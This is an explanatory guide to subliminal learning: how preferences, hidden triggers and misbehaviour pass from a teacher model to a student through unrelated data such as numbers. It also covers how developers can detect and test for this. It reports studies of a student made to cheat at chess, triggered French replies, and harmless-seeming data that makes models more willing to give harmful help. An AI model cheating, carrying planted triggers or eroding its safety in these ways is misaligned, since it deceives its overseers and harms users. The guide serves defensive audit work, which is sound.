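The student named owls more often than the control did. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait passed on was harmful behaviour instead of a favourite animal.

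The effect varies greatly between traits and models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and added politicians. Qwen2.5 7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78% after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him. But it named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them, and Ministral 8B hardly changed. Lists of chess moves generally had a weaker effect than numbers.

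### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem for a simple case in which the teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes a small training step towards a trait. If the student then takes a small enough step towards imitating the teacher, on any data at all, that step can't move it away from the trait, as measured by the teacher's training loss.

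A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's preference from unrelated data. The weight a is the model's preference for owls, and the model outputs the number 2a + b. The teacher and student both start with a and b at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its a to 0.1, which also raises its output to 0.2. The student is then trained to output 0.2. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the student's a by 0.04 and its b by 0.02. The student now has a slight preference for owls, although it was trained only on the teacher's number.

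If both models computed −2a + b instead, the teacher's output would be −0.2 and the student's a would still rise, because the two minus signs cancel. If only the student used −2a + b, training it to output 0.2 would lower its a. In general, if J lists each weight's influence on the output and δ is the teacher's change in weights, the student's weights change in proportion to JᵀJδ. The dot product of this change with δ is proportional to |Jδ|², which can't be negative but can be zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a noticeable trait.

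The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but an instruction does not change them. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction shifts the model's internal activity in one main direction and that the student learns a similar shift. Cancelling the shift in the trained student removed over half of the trait. The trait did not transfer for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and adding the teacher's shift directly to the original model had no effect for those animals either.

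The signal can be concentrated in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely each token was under biased and neutral instructions, and found that five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the total difference.

### How much a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which suggested a shared starting point was necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on small models whose pretraining they could compare exactly. They trained many students on filtered numbers and counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

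| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. Transfer through numbers therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

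The pattern changed when students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities, as in on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of them, the unrelated teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own starting model did.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. Many experiments use LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at an intermediate number of additional weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. But Tang and colleagues found the effect when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters. Training all the weights may weaken the effect in larger models,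 but it is not a dependable safeguard.

### Skills, hidden triggers and cheating

A fondness for owls is harmless, so the more important question is what else can pass through unrelated data. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested three more complex traits, always with a teacher and student from the same starting model:

| Teacher's trait | Student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
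|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers | French in 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% with men's names |
| Cheats at chess | Numbers | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

For the French and chess traits, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the numbers alone. Letter counting passed to the student through ordinary text. These experiments show that such transfer is possible, but not how often it happens when developers aren't trying to produce it.

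A trait can also survive several rounds of generated data. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three chains of ten students, each a fresh copy of the same model trained on numbers generated by its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The first students did so in 55.6% of answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the model without this training never did. The chains came from selected teachers, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

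### Harmless text that weakens safety

Training data can also cause a fault that its writer doesn't have. Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, October 2026) fine-tuned three models on harmless requests that the models had tended to refuse, paired with ordinary helpful answers. A safety filter flagged none of the examples. After training, the models complied more often with harmful requests. On a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), their average scores on three safety tests were between 1.9 and 2.8, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 after training on ordinary harmless data.

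In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small model. In November, Clarke and colleagues found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data does not always weaken the effect of poisoned data.

### Recording who wrote and selected each item

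The author labels that help guard against model collapse also help trace faults to the generating model. For each generated reply, the shop should store the full prompt, the sampling settings and, if known, the generating model's own starting model. If a generating model later turns out to have a fault, the shop can then remove its replies and retrain, without having to guess which ones they are.

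Recording which model generated the data doesn't show what faults that model has. Testing the model helps only partly, because Tang and colleagues found that teacher models with similar measured preferences could pass on those preferences to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents had expressed them.

Selection can introduce a trait even when no model wrote the data. In the preliminary note *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to predict uniformly random numbers but left chosen numbers out of the loss, which changed the models' favourite animals. The shop should therefore also record every filter it applied and keep the rejected items.

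If there is no record of which model generated the training data, the student model's phrasing may help identify it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students reproduced their teachers' typical phrasing patterns. The method compares a student with a list of candidate teachers, so it is of little use if the true teacher isn't on the list.

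### Comparing generated data with human data

The shop can compare its generated replies with the staff's, topic by topic. It should look for rare topics that the generator has left out and for features that predict the decision too well. Word overlap is one such feature, and it can lead models to judge wrongly whether one sentence implies another. The shop should also check a sample of the generated replies for factual errors, because any student model can learn these, whatever model it started from.

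This comparison can miss a subliminal trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it would pick out the teacher's list 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful classifier might do better, but reading the lists would not reveal the trait.

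Simple statistics carry the trait in some models. When Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only the frequencies of its first numbers, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Comparing frequencies might therefore show that two sources differ, but not what a student would learn from the difference.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a more direct audit that reconstructs the teacher's instruction from the data the teacher generated. The audit approximately recovered the instruction even from datasets that had not changed the student's behaviour. These results concern animal preferences set by an instruction, and a trait that a teacher acquired in training may be harder to put into words.

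### Watching how examples behave during training

Another check is to train a classifier and record the probability it gives to each example's correct label after every pass through the data. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) summarises these records by confidence (the average probability), variability (its standard deviation) and correctness (how often the classifier is right). If the probabilities for an email's correct topic are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after three successive passes, its confidence is 0.5 and its variability is about 0.24. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, hard ones are low on both, and ambiguous ones have high variability.

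Plotting all the examples can show which kinds are missing. Text from Gemma 3 27B resembled human data for sentiment classification, but it contained no hard examples for labelling emotions and no easy ones for analysing grammar.

The plots are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In sentiment classification, training on data from each of four models gave 38% to 43% accuracy, compared with 58% for human data, even though some of the generated datasets had similar plots. Lago and colleagues also found many near-duplicates, and often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed.

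A consistent error can look like good data in this check. If every generated reply wrongly gives a 14-day returns period, the classifier will learn it quickly and the examples will appear easy. Whether an example was easy also depended more on the classifier for generated examples than for human ones, so the shop should repeat the check with a second classifier. Lago and colleagues studied labelling tasks, not hidden traits, so a normal plot is no evidence that a subliminal trait is absent.

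### Using a teacher from another model family

If the shop's small model is a Qwen model, choosing a teacher from another family should weaken any hidden trait carried by sampled text. The shop should check which model the teacher was built from, because two models with different names may share a starting model.

Using an unrelated teacher gives weaker protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. It may also fail with ordinary prose, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. It does not prevent faults in the style or content of the answers. Weak recovery from distractions, which some teachers pass on through correct solutions, may be one such fault. An unrelated teacher's answers are also likely to be less familiar to the student, which can make them worse training data.

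### Testing the trained student

The most important check is to compare the student with a control. The shop can train a second copy of its small model on the same emails, but with replies from staff or an unrelated model. If the student recommends one brand of kettle and the control doesn't, the larger model's replies are the likely cause, though the shop should repeat the training with other random seeds before drawing that conclusion.

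The test should use the live service's system prompt and others as well, because a score of zero under one prompt doesn't rule out the fault under another. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Vo and colleagues found that their tenth students never mentioned owls without the usual system prompt, although their internal activity was still shifted. When the researchers added that shift to the original model, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of answers without the system prompt.

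Sampled answers can also miss a smaller change. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a teacher that hated owls never named the owl as their favourite animal, but gave it a higher probability than the original model did. If the shop can read the model's probabilities, it should compare those too.

Faults with hidden triggers are the hardest to find. The student that sometimes answered in French did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names, so a test of ten such prompts would miss the fault about 7% of the time (0.765¹⁰). A test with only men's names would almost certainly miss it, however many prompts it used. The shop can test pairs of emails that differ only in the customer's name, country or product, but it can't try every possible trigger.

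The shop should also run a safety test before and after fine-tuning. One model in *Safety Offset Learning* became more willing to help with harmful requests, but its refusal rate on ordinary requests barely changed, from 3.0% to 3.5%. A test on routine emails would not have revealed the increased willingness to help with harmful requests.
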